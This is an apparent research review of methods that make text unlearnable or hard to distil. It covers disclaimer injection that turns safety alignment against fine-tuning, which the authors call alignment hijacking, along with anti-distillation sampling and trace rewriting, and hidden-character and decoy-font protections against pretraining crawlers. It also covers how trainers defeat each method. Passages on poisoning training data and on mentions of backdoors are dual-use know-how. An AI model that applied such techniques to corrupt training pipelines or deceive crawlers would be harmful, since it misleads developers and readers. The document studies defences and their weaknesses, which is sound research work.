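Here $p$ is the model's normal prediction and $p_{-l}$ is its prediction without layer $l$. If skipping the layer doesn't change the prediction, $\xi$ is zero. If skipping the layer turns a prediction of 90% for one token and 10% for another into an even split, $\xi$ is 0.37.

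Some layers barely affected answers to ordinary questions in the normally fine-tuned model but clearly affected them in the model trained with disclaimers. Zhang and Sun then copied these layers from the second model into the first. The hybrid failed on the task, much like the model trained with disclaimers, but still handled unrelated questions normally. They call this effect alignment hijacking.

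The swap is good evidence that the damage is in these layers, but weaker evidence that the layers have anything to do with safety. Fine-tuning changes many layers, and moving the most altered ones into another model would probably transfer the damage whatever their role. The safety explanation would have more support if the same layers became active when the original model refuses a dangerous request, and if the hybrid kept working after a swap of other layers.

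Two of the paper's own results fit the explanation badly. In the first, the damaged model is asked in which country the film *Torpedo Bay* was shot. It fluently and confidently misdescribes the film as a New Zealand drama from 2014, instead of refusing or giving a warning.

The other is an experiment with the base version of Llama-3-8B, before any alignment. Zhang and Sun trained it on the protected data first and aligned it afterwards, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 29.14%, compared with 56.51% for unprotected data. An unaligned model has no safety mechanism that could interfere with its learning at that stage, so the disclaimers may well work for some other reason. Zhang and Sun present the result as a sign that the method is robust, which it may be, but this is hard to reconcile with their listing weakly aligned models as a limitation.

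### Paraphrasing with the warning left in

Zhang and Sun simulated an adaptive trainer by having a language model paraphrase every protected example once and then fine-tuning on the result. Scores changed by less than 3%, and the protection was just as strong.

The paraphraser had instructions to preserve the meaning, constraints and answer of each example. A warning is part of the text's meaning and reads like a constraint, so a paraphraser that followed these instructions would reword the warning and keep it. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the exact wording of the warnings matters, and apparently it doesn't. The experiment doesn't test whether a trainer can remove the warnings, and the main text reports no experiment in which the trainer deletes them.

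The disclaimers look easy to delete because Disclaimer Injection only adds a sentence, always at the beginning in the main experiments, and removing it restores the original question exactly. A trainer who reads ten examples will notice that a question about a lamp starts with a product warning. A classifier like Zhang and Sun's own might find such sentences automatically, though they trained theirs on hazardous inputs in general.

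In the method's defence, a trainer who doesn't know the data is protected might well run a standard paraphrase that leaves the warnings in. Such a paraphrase could also accidentally remove Java and colleagues' inserted words, but it is much less likely to remove a whole sentence.

However, many trainers clean their data, often with a different goal from paraphrasing. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a system for preparing pretraining data, prompts its rewriting model to keep the meaning but delete clearly irrelevant content, which would seem to include a product warning before a question about folklore. *FLUX* (2026) removes lines containing phrases typical of cookie notices, and *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) uses a language model to filter web text line by line. For fine-tuning data, *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) lists nine projects that strip stock openings, some of them safety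 preambles, mostly from the answers rather than the questions. None of these systems targets Disclaimer Injection, and a filter that works on whole lines would miss a warning on the same line as the question, but trainers already have tools for removing irrelevant or stock text and use them regularly.

*Alignment Override Unlearnable Data*, an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, lists filtering out misplaced disclaimers as the first countermeasure. It lists no independent reproduction of Zhang and Sun's results.

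An owner could make deletion harder by choosing warnings that fit the text's subject. In a text about medicines or power tools, a sentence about the risk of injury may be real content, so a trainer who deletes all such sentences loses some of the advice. Zhang and Sun's method also allows warnings in the middle or at the end of a text. It remains unclear whether a relevant warning protects as well as an irrelevant one.

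### Learning that depends on the warning

The scores may also be low because the model learned the task but applies it only to questions that include a warning. Every training question had a warning, but no test question did.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied this kind of dependence. They fine-tuned models with an irrelevant sentence in every prompt, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and tested them without it. In one set-up, the irrelevant prompts partly or completely suppressed learned habits, such as answering in French, but in another they made the learned behaviour carry over better. They ran most of these tests only once per condition.

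They also found that using thousands of rewordings of a prompt, instead of a single fixed one, weakened the dependence. Zhang and Sun varied their warnings, which should help to rule out this dependence. But all their warnings share the same stern tone and position, so a model could easily recognise them as a group. A control with equally varied but neutral sentences, such as ones about the weather, would show how much of the drop has to do with safety, but the main text doesn't include one.

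The trainer can also run a simple test by putting a warning in front of the test questions. If accuracy recovers, the model has learned the task, and the trainer can use it by adding a warning to every user question. For TextCloak, the equivalent would be to rewrite the test questions in the style of the protected ones. Zhao and colleagues have published their code, so a trainer could also run TextCloak on other questions and train a model to reverse it, much as LightShed does with protective noise on images.

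Work on a related technique suggests that prompts can often still elicit such abilities. Some researchers fine-tune models on insecure computer code under a prompt that calls the model malicious, so that the bad behaviour doesn't spread to normal use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the prompt "You write secure code" could still elicit the behaviour afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same with other harmless prompts, including one that describes the model as direct and honest.

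Dependence on the warning can't explain everything, though. A model that ignored its training whenever the warning was missing would score roughly the same as it did zero-shot, but both methods seem to push some models well below that. This explanation also doesn't fit TextCloak's results on mixed data, where four-fifths of the training questions looked just like the test questions and the model still got most of the test questions wrong.

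## Reasoning traces written to resist distillation

A company that sells access to a language model generates new text for each customer, so it has many more ways to make its text hard to learn from than an author trying to protect an existing essay. Since 2025 researchers have developed several such methods, and a few have tested what happens when a trainer rewrites the text.

### Distillation and the provider's freedom

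In distillation, a trainer sends thousands of questions to one model, the teacher, and fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, on the responses. The most valuable part of a response is usually the reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model then solved 74.9% of the test problems, compared with 6.1% when they trained it on the final answers alone.

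Here the provider, the company that runs the teacher, takes the place of the data owner. It has more freedom than an author, who has to stay faithful to one finished text and give every reader the same version. The provider only needs a correct answer and a trace that the customer can follow, and thousands of different traces would do. It can choose among them word by word, or give a customer it suspects of distillation a different kind of trace from everyone else. It can also improve its protection later, at least for responses it hasn't sent yet. But it has to protect each response as it goes out, without knowing what the trainer will ask next.

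### Antidistillation sampling

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student. The provider doesn't know the student, so it estimates the harm on a proxy student, which plays the role of a surrogate model. The new probability of a token $x_{t+1}$ is

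$$\tilde{p}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p_T(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \lambda\, \Delta(x_{t+1})\Big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is), $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The harm $\Delta$ is the rise in the proxy's loss on a chosen task after one small training step on that token:

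$$\Delta(x_{t+1}) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p_P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

TextCloak's reward also depends on a single training step, but it scores a whole batch of rewritten questions instead of one token.

The table shows an invented example with three candidate words and a temperature of 1.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Estimated harm | With $\lambda = 1$ | With $\lambda = 3$ |
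|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 70.0% | 0 | 46% | 5% |
| combine | 29.9% | 1 | 53% | 41% |
| fibre | 0.1% | 3 | 1% | 55% |

The teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another at the lower strength, but at the higher strength a nonsensical word becomes the most likely choice. This happens because the harm enters the formula through an exponential, so it can outweigh the word's tiny probability.

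Real traces deteriorate in this way too. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that, with settings that left the teacher at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), a strength within that range cut the same teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.9% to 38.6%, so the teacher's loss of accuracy evidently depends a lot on other settings. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, used another teacher and found repetition loops in 10% of the traces and no final answer in 19%.

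Running the proxy for every token also takes more time and memory. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a batch of responses took 89.2 seconds instead of 25.8 and needed nearly twice the peak memory.

Defensive output generation, or DOGe (2025), avoids the extra computation during generation by fine-tuning the teacher's last layer. The fine-tuning rewards the teacher for doing well and penalises it if a student trained on its outputs would do well. But the provider has to retrain the layer to change the strength of the defence, and the traces sound at least as unnatural as those from antidistillation sampling. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the traces sounded from 1 to 5. Ordinary traces scored 4.12, those from antidistillation sampling 2.31 and those from DOGe 2.03.

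### Correct answers with unusable reasoning

Most of these papers measure the cost to customers by the teacher's accuracy, which can miss a lot of damage. Dao and colleagues found traces that ended in the right answer after passages of meaningless tokens or a sudden change of language. They call this "anti-distillation hacking". In a blind check of 50 traces from antidistillation sampling, only 31 contained strictly valid reasoning. (An unprotected teacher makes mistakes too, so the method is not to blame for all of the other 19.)

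A common testing procedure, answer forcing, can hide the problem further. After the model writes its trace, the experimenter appends the words "Final Answer" and lets it generate a few more tokens. A trace that solves the problem early and then repeats itself until it is cut off can still count as correct. Ngo and Chattopadhyay saw this with DOGe, where a student reached 91% accuracy because the beginnings of the degenerate traces were intact. In that case, the provider had made the text worse for readers without preventing others from training on it successfully.

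### Deleting repetitions and asking again

The damage to the text also helps the trainer, because repeated passages are easy to find. Libon and colleagues deleted them from traces produced by antidistillation sampling. At the stronger settings, students trained on the raw traces had scored lower than they did before distillation, which suggested that the data was useless. After the deletion, students scored higher than they did before distillation at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

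Libon and colleagues also let the trainer query the teacher again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, students at the three weakest protection settings did almost as well as students trained on unprotected traces. A provider could limit the number of queries, but a protected teacher makes more mistakes, so honest customers also have to repeat queries. When they gave the trainer only as many queries as an honest customer would need, students recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

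Filtering out bad traces helps less. Dao and colleagues discarded the 20% of traces to which a language model assigned the lowest probability. With antidistillation sampling, filtering changed the student's accuracy by less than three points in either direction. With their own method, which adds a small trained module to the teacher, filtering raised accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6% at the strongest setting and by one to five points at the others.

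### Rewriting finished traces

The provider can instead let the teacher write a normal trace and change it before sending it out. PART, a method from 2025, removes the model's self-talk and puts each intermediate conclusion before the step that leads to it. Ma and colleagues say it preserves the meaning well but has a limited effect on students.

They go further and have a second language model rewrite the trace while keeping the answer. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriter, fine-tuned three proxy students on 100 traces rewritten under each instruction, and kept the instructions that hurt the students' performance most. The winning instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on the rewritten traces.

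| Task | Student | Normal traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The largest drop was 61.3 percentage points, for the Qwen model on GSM8K. Much of it is probably damage to ability the model already had. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 49.9% of GSM8K problems without any training. The two teams tested the model differently, but these figures give a retained gain of around −145%.

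The setup of the main experiment also favored the provider. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes, and the protected responses were more accurate than the originals. A real provider would want to protect its best model, so it would not have a much stronger model to do the rewriting. When the 120-billion-parameter model served as both teacher and rewriter, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 34.6 points, which is still a large drop but smaller than the 49.1 points in the main experiment. The teacher's accuracy stayed about the same.

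It is less clear whether customers would accept the text. A language model rated the rewritten traces 3.73 out of 5 for readability, against 3.96 for the originals, but language models handle jargon far better than most people. The instruction is explicitly meant to obscure the reasoning for non-specialists, who include pupils wanting help with homework. Only a test with human readers could show whether people can still use the text.

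The jargon itself may not cause the damage. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to solve the problems in this style directly, students trained on the results came within 3% of the accuracy of those trained on normal traces. Perhaps the small teacher largely didn't follow the instruction, or perhaps the rewriter also drops or compresses steps when it translates a trace into jargon, and the student learns less without those steps in full.

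### When paraphrasing makes things worse

By the general argument from paraphrase, a trainer should be able to remove the protection by rewording the traces. Ma and colleagues tried this with Parrot, a paraphrasing model from 2021, and the student models did even worse. Their explanation is that paraphrasing further destroys the traces' structure.

That explanation is plausible, but it points to a weakness in Parrot more than a strength of the protection. In a separate watermarking experiment, the team inserted a short hidden message into 10% of otherwise useful traces and paraphrased them with Parrot, and the students' accuracy fell there too. Parrot apparently harms mathematical reasoning, protected or not. A trainer in 2026 would paraphrase with a general language model, which the paper did not test.

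### Style steering against a weak and a strong rewriter

Ngo and Chattopadhyay did test one, on a protection that also works through style. They steer the teacher by changing its internal activity while it writes. For each style, they collect 200 pairs of plain and styled responses to the same problems and average the difference in activity between them. The result is a direction $\hat{v}$, scaled to length 1, which they add to the activity $x_t$ at a chosen layer:

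$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha \, \|x_t\| \, \hat{v}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength, and multiplying by the length of $x_t$ keeps the push in proportion as the activity grows or shrinks. The method needs no proxy student and slows the teacher only slightly. It uses four styles:

- Scratchpad thinks aloud in informal prose.
- Distractor starts with an unrelated topic, such as cooking or weather, and then drops it.
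- Dead-end works out a wrong answer before retracting it.
- Jargon uses dense technical vocabulary.

The provider can apply a different style to each request, so a trainer who repeats a question may not see the same pattern twice. It sends steered text only to customers it suspects of distillation, which spares everyone else but makes the protection depend on catching almost every suspicious request. Student models suffered little harm when half or fewer of their training traces were steered, and the harm became pronounced only at three-quarters.

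When all traces were steered, accuracy on GSM8K fell by roughly 9% to 11% for three student models and 6% to 7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. The Distractor style alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The traces contain few repetition loops, but not all of them read naturally. One solution to an arithmetic problem about babysitting opened with "refractive interactional entropy notwithstanding".

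Ngo and Chattopadhyay compared two rewriters that a trainer might use to restore the traces. Students still did badly when trained on traces rewritten by DIPPER, an older model that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. Rewriting with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, made the traces easy to learn from again. The researchers gave it a generic prompt that did not mention the four styles. They instructed it to keep every fact, calculation and step in order, remove anything irrelevant to the answer, and write plainly "as if written by a single careful tutor".

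The language model was explicitly allowed to leave out irrelevant material, which probably explains the difference as much as its ability does. DIPPER rewords what it is given, so a digression about cooking stays in, reworded, just as the disclaimers described earlier survived paraphrasing. Running the language model once with an instruction to preserve everything would separate the two explanations.

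The rewriter was also slightly larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and could presumably solve many of these problems itself. A trainer who wants to copy a leading model has no rewriter that strong, but would hardly need one to defeat this protection, because deleting a digression or a retracted mistake is much easier than solving the problem. The three most disruptive styles even became the easiest to learn from after rewriting. Ngo and Chattopadhyay think this is because those traces were long and contained plenty of detail for the rewriter to use.

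Nobody appears to have run the same rewriter on Ma and colleagues' traces, which had a far larger effect on student models. The rewriter should undo the damage if it comes from the vocabulary, but if steps are missing, it would have to work them out.

### Added patterns and missing steps

A simple problem might ask how much 12 pens cost if they come in packs of three at £2 a pack. A provider could spoil the solution in two ways.

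| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Normal | Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs at £2 each cost £8. |
| Added pattern | Bread dough rises faster in a warm room. That is irrelevant here. Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs at £2 each cost £8. |
| Missing step | The pens cost £8. |

A rewriter can repair the version with the added pattern without knowing any arithmetic, because the whole solution is still in the text. To repair the version with the missing step, it has to work out the step itself. Any current model can do that for the pens problem, but a weak rewriter may be unable to if the missing step is the key idea of a difficult proof.

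Removing information is therefore the more robust protection, but the customer loses that information as well as the trainer. Hartman and colleagues look for sentences that the student needs but the customer can do without. They measure how strongly each sentence influences the later parts of a trace. Many of the influential sentences contain plans, doubts or checks, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and no calculation. Their method, TARS, deletes up to 30 sentences from a finished trace, starting with these influential sentences, and leaves the final answer unchanged.

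Students learned less from the shortened traces on GSM8K, and so did two of the three students on MATH. The harm tended to grow with the number of deletions. The third student on MATH, Llama-3.2-1B, did no worse with the shortened traces, perhaps because it had learned so little from the full ones. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, the deletions had no effect.

Deleting many sentences is also hard to hide. A language model rated the GSM8K traces 4.89 out of 5 before any deletion, 4.68 with up to five sentences deleted and 1.06 with up to 30. Solutions to these school problems are too short to contain 30 sentences of unnecessary planning, so the method starts to delete calculations as well.

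To simulate an adaptive trainer, Hartman and colleagues asked the teacher each question four times and kept the longest response. Unsurprisingly, this didn't restore the students' accuracy, because every response had gone through the same deletions. A better test would be to have a language model fill the gaps. Plans and checks are probably among the easier gaps to fill, since the surrounding calculations show what the plan must have been.

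### Filling the gaps in summaries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a weak model could expand such summaries into traces good enough to learn from.

How well summaries hinder distillation depends on what the trainer does next. Earlier studies tested students straight after distillation, but developers often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers. In an experiment with an open teacher, a student with 3 billion parameters did worse after training on expanded summaries than after training on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the difference essentially disappeared on the harder mathematics problems. Summaries from commercial models gave similar results.

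The expanded traces can differ from the hidden ones, as long as they enable the student to solve some difficult problems occasionally. Reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. For the same reason, it may undo a protection that only makes the student less reliable.

Javaheri and colleagues also report that, at low and medium strength, the effect of antidistillation sampling faded after reinforcement learning. It persisted at high strength, but at that setting the teacher lost 86% of its accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the small student in that test gained little from normal traces, which left little for a protection to remove. Distillation from normal traces followed by reinforcement learning averaged 41.6%, only 1.3 points above reinforcement learning alone. The experiment on summaries is more informative because its student gained 6.2 points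 from normal traces, averaging 30.5% with them and 24.3% with reinforcement learning alone.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that it is practical for providers to leave more out of the summaries, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a trainer who wants to copy the model's skill. They see more promise in detecting suspicious patterns across many queries, which an author can't do with a published text.

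The students that went through both distillation and reinforcement learning had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks were mathematical. Reinforcement learning works well on these tasks because a program can check each answer. No such check exists for legal advice or literary criticism, so a student that learned from incomplete reasoning would have a harder time making up for what was missing.

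## Protecting a single document in large-scale pretraining

Many people who publish text online have a blog or a few hundred articles, not a dataset of labelled examples. A developer may collect their pages along with much of the web to pretrain a language model. Nearly all text protections so far have been tested in fine-tuning, where the protected text was usually a large part of the training data.

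In pretraining, one author's share is tiny. Suppose a blogger has written 1,000 posts of 500 tokens each, and a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3. The posts then make up

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 500}{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000000033$$

of the data, or about 3 parts in 100 million. If each training step uses four million tokens, the whole run takes 3.75 million steps. The posts appear in at most 1,000 of those steps, and each supplies one token in 8,000. Nothing the blogger does to them could noticeably change the model's benchmark scores, so those scores can't show whether a protection worked.

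Pretraining has no class labels for a marker to predict. Most of the blogger's facts will also appear elsewhere in the training data. The model can learn how vaccines work from thousands of other pages, for example, so the blogger can withhold only what appears nowhere else, such as original findings, private details, exact wording and perhaps a personal style.

### How ExpShield protects one document

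ExpShield, which Liu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, protects the exact wording. It adds material to a page's source code that readers don't see but crawlers collect. If $x$ is the original document, $x_\delta$ the version with added material $\delta$, and $D_{\setminus x}$ the rest of the training data, the owner wants

$$\min_{\delta} \; \text{Adv}(x;\, \theta^*_\delta) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*_\delta \in \arg\min_\theta L(D_{\setminus x} \cup x_\delta;\, \theta)$$

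In the first part, the owner chooses the alteration so that an attacker can learn as little as possible about the original document from the resulting model. In the second part, the trainer finds parameters that fit all the data, including the altered document. "Adv" is the attacker's advantage over guessing. In membership inference, for example, an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, and the advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

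The owner must also keep every original word and limit how much text is added. With a budget of 0.4, ExpShield may add up to 40 tokens for every 100 in the original.

Owners cannot solve this problem directly because they don't know the rest of the data or how the trainer will use it. Liu and colleagues therefore look for words that a model is likely to memorise. They hypothesise that these are the hard-to-predict words, which they find with GPT-2. In one test, deleting the hardest-to-predict 40% of tokens before training lowered one membership attack's AUC from 0.83 to 0.56, while deleting a random 40% lowered it only to 0.68. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing. With a simpler attack, the AUCs after the two deletions were 0.57 and 0.62. The hypothesis therefore has some support, but the choice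 of words mattered less with the simpler attack.

ExpShield then places its additions at the hard-to-predict words. Some versions insert random or very unlikely tokens in front of them. The most effective version splits the words with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. GPT-2 normally encodes "language" as one token, but a zero-width space in the middle turns it into four. The model spends much of its training on predicting these fragments and learns less about the original sequence of words.

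Readers see an unchanged page. Liu and colleagues hide whole inserted words by setting their font size to zero or positioning them off the screen. They report that zero-width characters don't interfere with search, text selection or screen readers, and that automatic translation still works for most words. Hidden words are more of a problem for screen readers.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues further trained existing models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on emails, news articles or doctor-patient conversations, and did not pretrain any themselves. They deliberately let the models overfit slightly, which increases memorisation and makes the test harder for the owner. The table shows the AUC of the best of four membership attacks on long texts.

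| Model and data | Unprotected | Random tokens, budget 0.4 | Split words, budget 0.4 | Split words, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, patient conversations | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| OPT-350M, emails | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-7B, patient conversations | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The effect is large, but the drop from 0.95 to 0.55 highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best result for a text model. It comes from a test on GPT-2 in which the attacker had tampered with the model beforehand to make it leak more. The 7-billion-parameter model still leaked some information even when ExpShield added as many tokens as the text contained.

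ExpShield also made it harder to extract the text. Liu and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100,000 times to make the model produce a given run of 10 or 20 tokens, and the attacker was consistently less likely to succeed with protected text.

Liu and colleagues tested only older attacks, and newer ones may find more. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise fine-tuning data from a model's predictions. On fine-tuned transformer models, it reached an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.62 for an attack based on the loss alone.

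The membership results also assume that the attacker has the original text. Someone who saved the page's source code could instead query the model with the inserted material. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues propose using the insertions as a watermark that can be detected this way. For all five versions they tried, which did not include split words, the probability of the result arising by chance was below one in a million. The model had memorised the insertions instead of the text. This could give an author evidence of scraping, but it would not help a patient hide that a conversation was in the data.

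Liu and colleagues don't aim for unlearnability, but one of their results comes close to it. They compared training on protected conversations with leaving those conversations out. With 5% of the data protected, leaving out the protected part raised the model's perplexity on new conversations by 0.17, and including it raised perplexity by 0.26. With 80% protected, the increases were 8.6 and 10.9. Training on the protected conversations was therefore slightly worse than leaving them out. This is probably partly because a model trained to predict zero-width characters predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model learned a particular fact.

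### Repetition and corpus size in the Hubble models

During fine-tuning, a model may see a text several times in a small dataset. To measure how much models memorise in pretraining instead, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They used book passages, invented biographies and test questions as inserted texts, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows the AUC of the best membership attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

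| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU exam questions | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single copy, the attacks did little better than guessing, even though the texts were unprotected. A blogger whose posts appear once in a pretraining corpus therefore has little of this kind of leakage to prevent. Texts that appear dozens of times are at much greater risk, but other people have usually made most of the copies, and the owner can't add protection to those. Liu and colleagues intend ExpShield for text that has not spread widely, which is the text that needs it least in pretraining.

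For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. (The backdoors described earlier, by contrast, needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as the corpus grew.) A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 30 times larger than the 500-billion-token one and should reduce memorisation further. Increasing model size has the opposite effect, since the 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer copies than the smaller ones did.

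How well a model remembers the texts also depends on when it sees them in training, which an author cannot control. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the texts were spread throughout. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on new text, the membership AUC for protected documents fell from 0.75 to 0.6.

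### Reciting a text and learning from it

Protection can keep a model from reciting a document without keeping it from learning what the document says. Suppose a local reporter writes, "The Harlow footbridge closed on Tuesday after divers found cracks in two of its piers," and protects the page before a model trains on it. The model can't complete the sentence when given the first half, and a membership attack doesn't detect that the page was in the training data. But when someone asks why the footbridge closed, the model answers that its piers were cracked. A model may also imitate a columnist's dry humour without being able to reproduce any of the columns.

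Wei and colleagues found this gap in practice when they trained further models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. These models could still answer newly worded questions about personal details. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was even better than the one trained on exact copies at giving details when the prompt contained only the person's name. Varied wording apparently helped it learn the facts themselves.

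Learning from paraphrases isn't guaranteed, however. The same models failed to answer MMLU exam questions after training on paraphrases of those questions.

A model may learn from a single copy of a document even if the membership signal is weak. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on questions from PopQA, a factual dataset, rose after the model had seen them once.

ExpShield keeps every original word in its original order, so the facts are still there for a model to learn. Liu and colleagues measured recitation, membership and perplexity, but did not ask their models about the content of the protected texts. Their results support the claim that ExpShield reduces memorisation, but not that it makes a text unlearnable.

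### Deduplication, filters and hidden text

Before pretraining, developers extract the text from each page, remove duplicates and discard low-quality documents. Any protection has to survive all three steps, unless it works by getting the document excluded at one of them.

Deduplication removes repeated text, so ExpShield avoids repeated patterns to keep its insertions from being removed. Deduplication also reduces memorisation by itself, as the Hubble results imply. But if an author publishes one article on several sites with different random insertions, the copies no longer match exactly. A simple deduplication tool could then keep them all, and the model would train on the article more often.

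Quality filters may drop a heavily altered page. Liu and colleagues count this as a success, which is fair if the owner only wants to stay out of the training set. Developers can drop such pages with little loss. In an experiment on removing dangerous knowledge, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that a filter discarded about 10% of the training data with little harm on most benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also found that filters based on perplexity or embeddings could not easily pick out their insertions. But they report this for a small budget, such as 0.1, while their best membership results need a budget of 0.4 or 1.

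Removing the hidden material is the bigger threat, because it restores the original text. Liu and colleagues found that their insertions survived four popular scraping tools. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that the largest open datasets use rule-based extractors. These don't necessarily check whether text is visible on the screen. Resiliparse, for instance, skips scripts, style sheets and a few other elements that are generally invisible. But visibility checks are easy to write, and decruft, a small open-source extractor, already deletes elements hidden by several common style settings.

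Zero-width characters are easier still to remove. The trainer's software already has to read every character to tokenize the text, so checking for them adds little work, even across the hundreds of billions of tokens that Liu and colleagues present as an obstacle. A trainer can't delete them everywhere, because some languages, such as Thai and Khmer, use them for line breaks, but there is little reason to keep them in English text.

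ShieldFont, a free web font from 2026, makes removal harder by changing the words themselves. Decoys replace about a quarter of the words in the page's code, and the font displays the correct words on the screen. According to TechSpot, only about one in ten passages that had passed FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational web pages, still passed with the decoys in. In the designers' tests, 55.8% of protected passages no longer made their original factual claim, so ShieldFont, unlike ExpShield, can keep some facts from a crawler. A trainer can recover the real words by running text recognition on a screenshot, though Liu and colleagues estimate that this costs 100 to 300 times as much as ordinary extraction. Screen readers read the decoys aloud unless the site uses a separate feature that is still in testing.

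Liu and colleagues did not test ExpShield against paraphrasing. Many developers now use language models to rewrite web pages for pretraining, and these models would probably drop zero-width characters. Rewriting would also make it harder for a model trained on the new text to recite the original wording, so the owner might get ExpShield's protection without using it, although the facts in the document would remain.

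### The missing pretraining experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have pretrained a large language model from scratch on a corpus containing protected documents and tested what the model learned from them. ExpShield's tests start from pretrained models, and Zhao and colleagues designed TextCloak, the newest of the text protections, for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and machine unlearning, note that there is also no formal guarantee that models don't retain knowledge from protected data.

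Hubble offers a practical design for such an experiment. Researchers could invent several thousand people, write a biography of each, and randomly assign the biographies to three groups. The first group would enter the corpus unprotected, the second would enter it protected, and the third would be left out. All the pages would go through the same extraction, deduplication and filtering as the rest of the corpus. Researchers would then ask the finished model newly worded questions about everyone. If its answers were no more accurate for people with protected biographies than for people left out of the corpus, the protection would have worked. The researchers would also have to report how many protected pages the filters had discarded, since those pages don't test whether the model could have learned from them.

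The whole Hubble project took about 200,000 GPU-hours, but training one model with a billion parameters would take only a small fraction of that. The model would still be far below commercial scale. A single copy of each biography might also have too small an effect on it to measure, so the researchers would need to vary the number of copies, as Wei and colleagues did.
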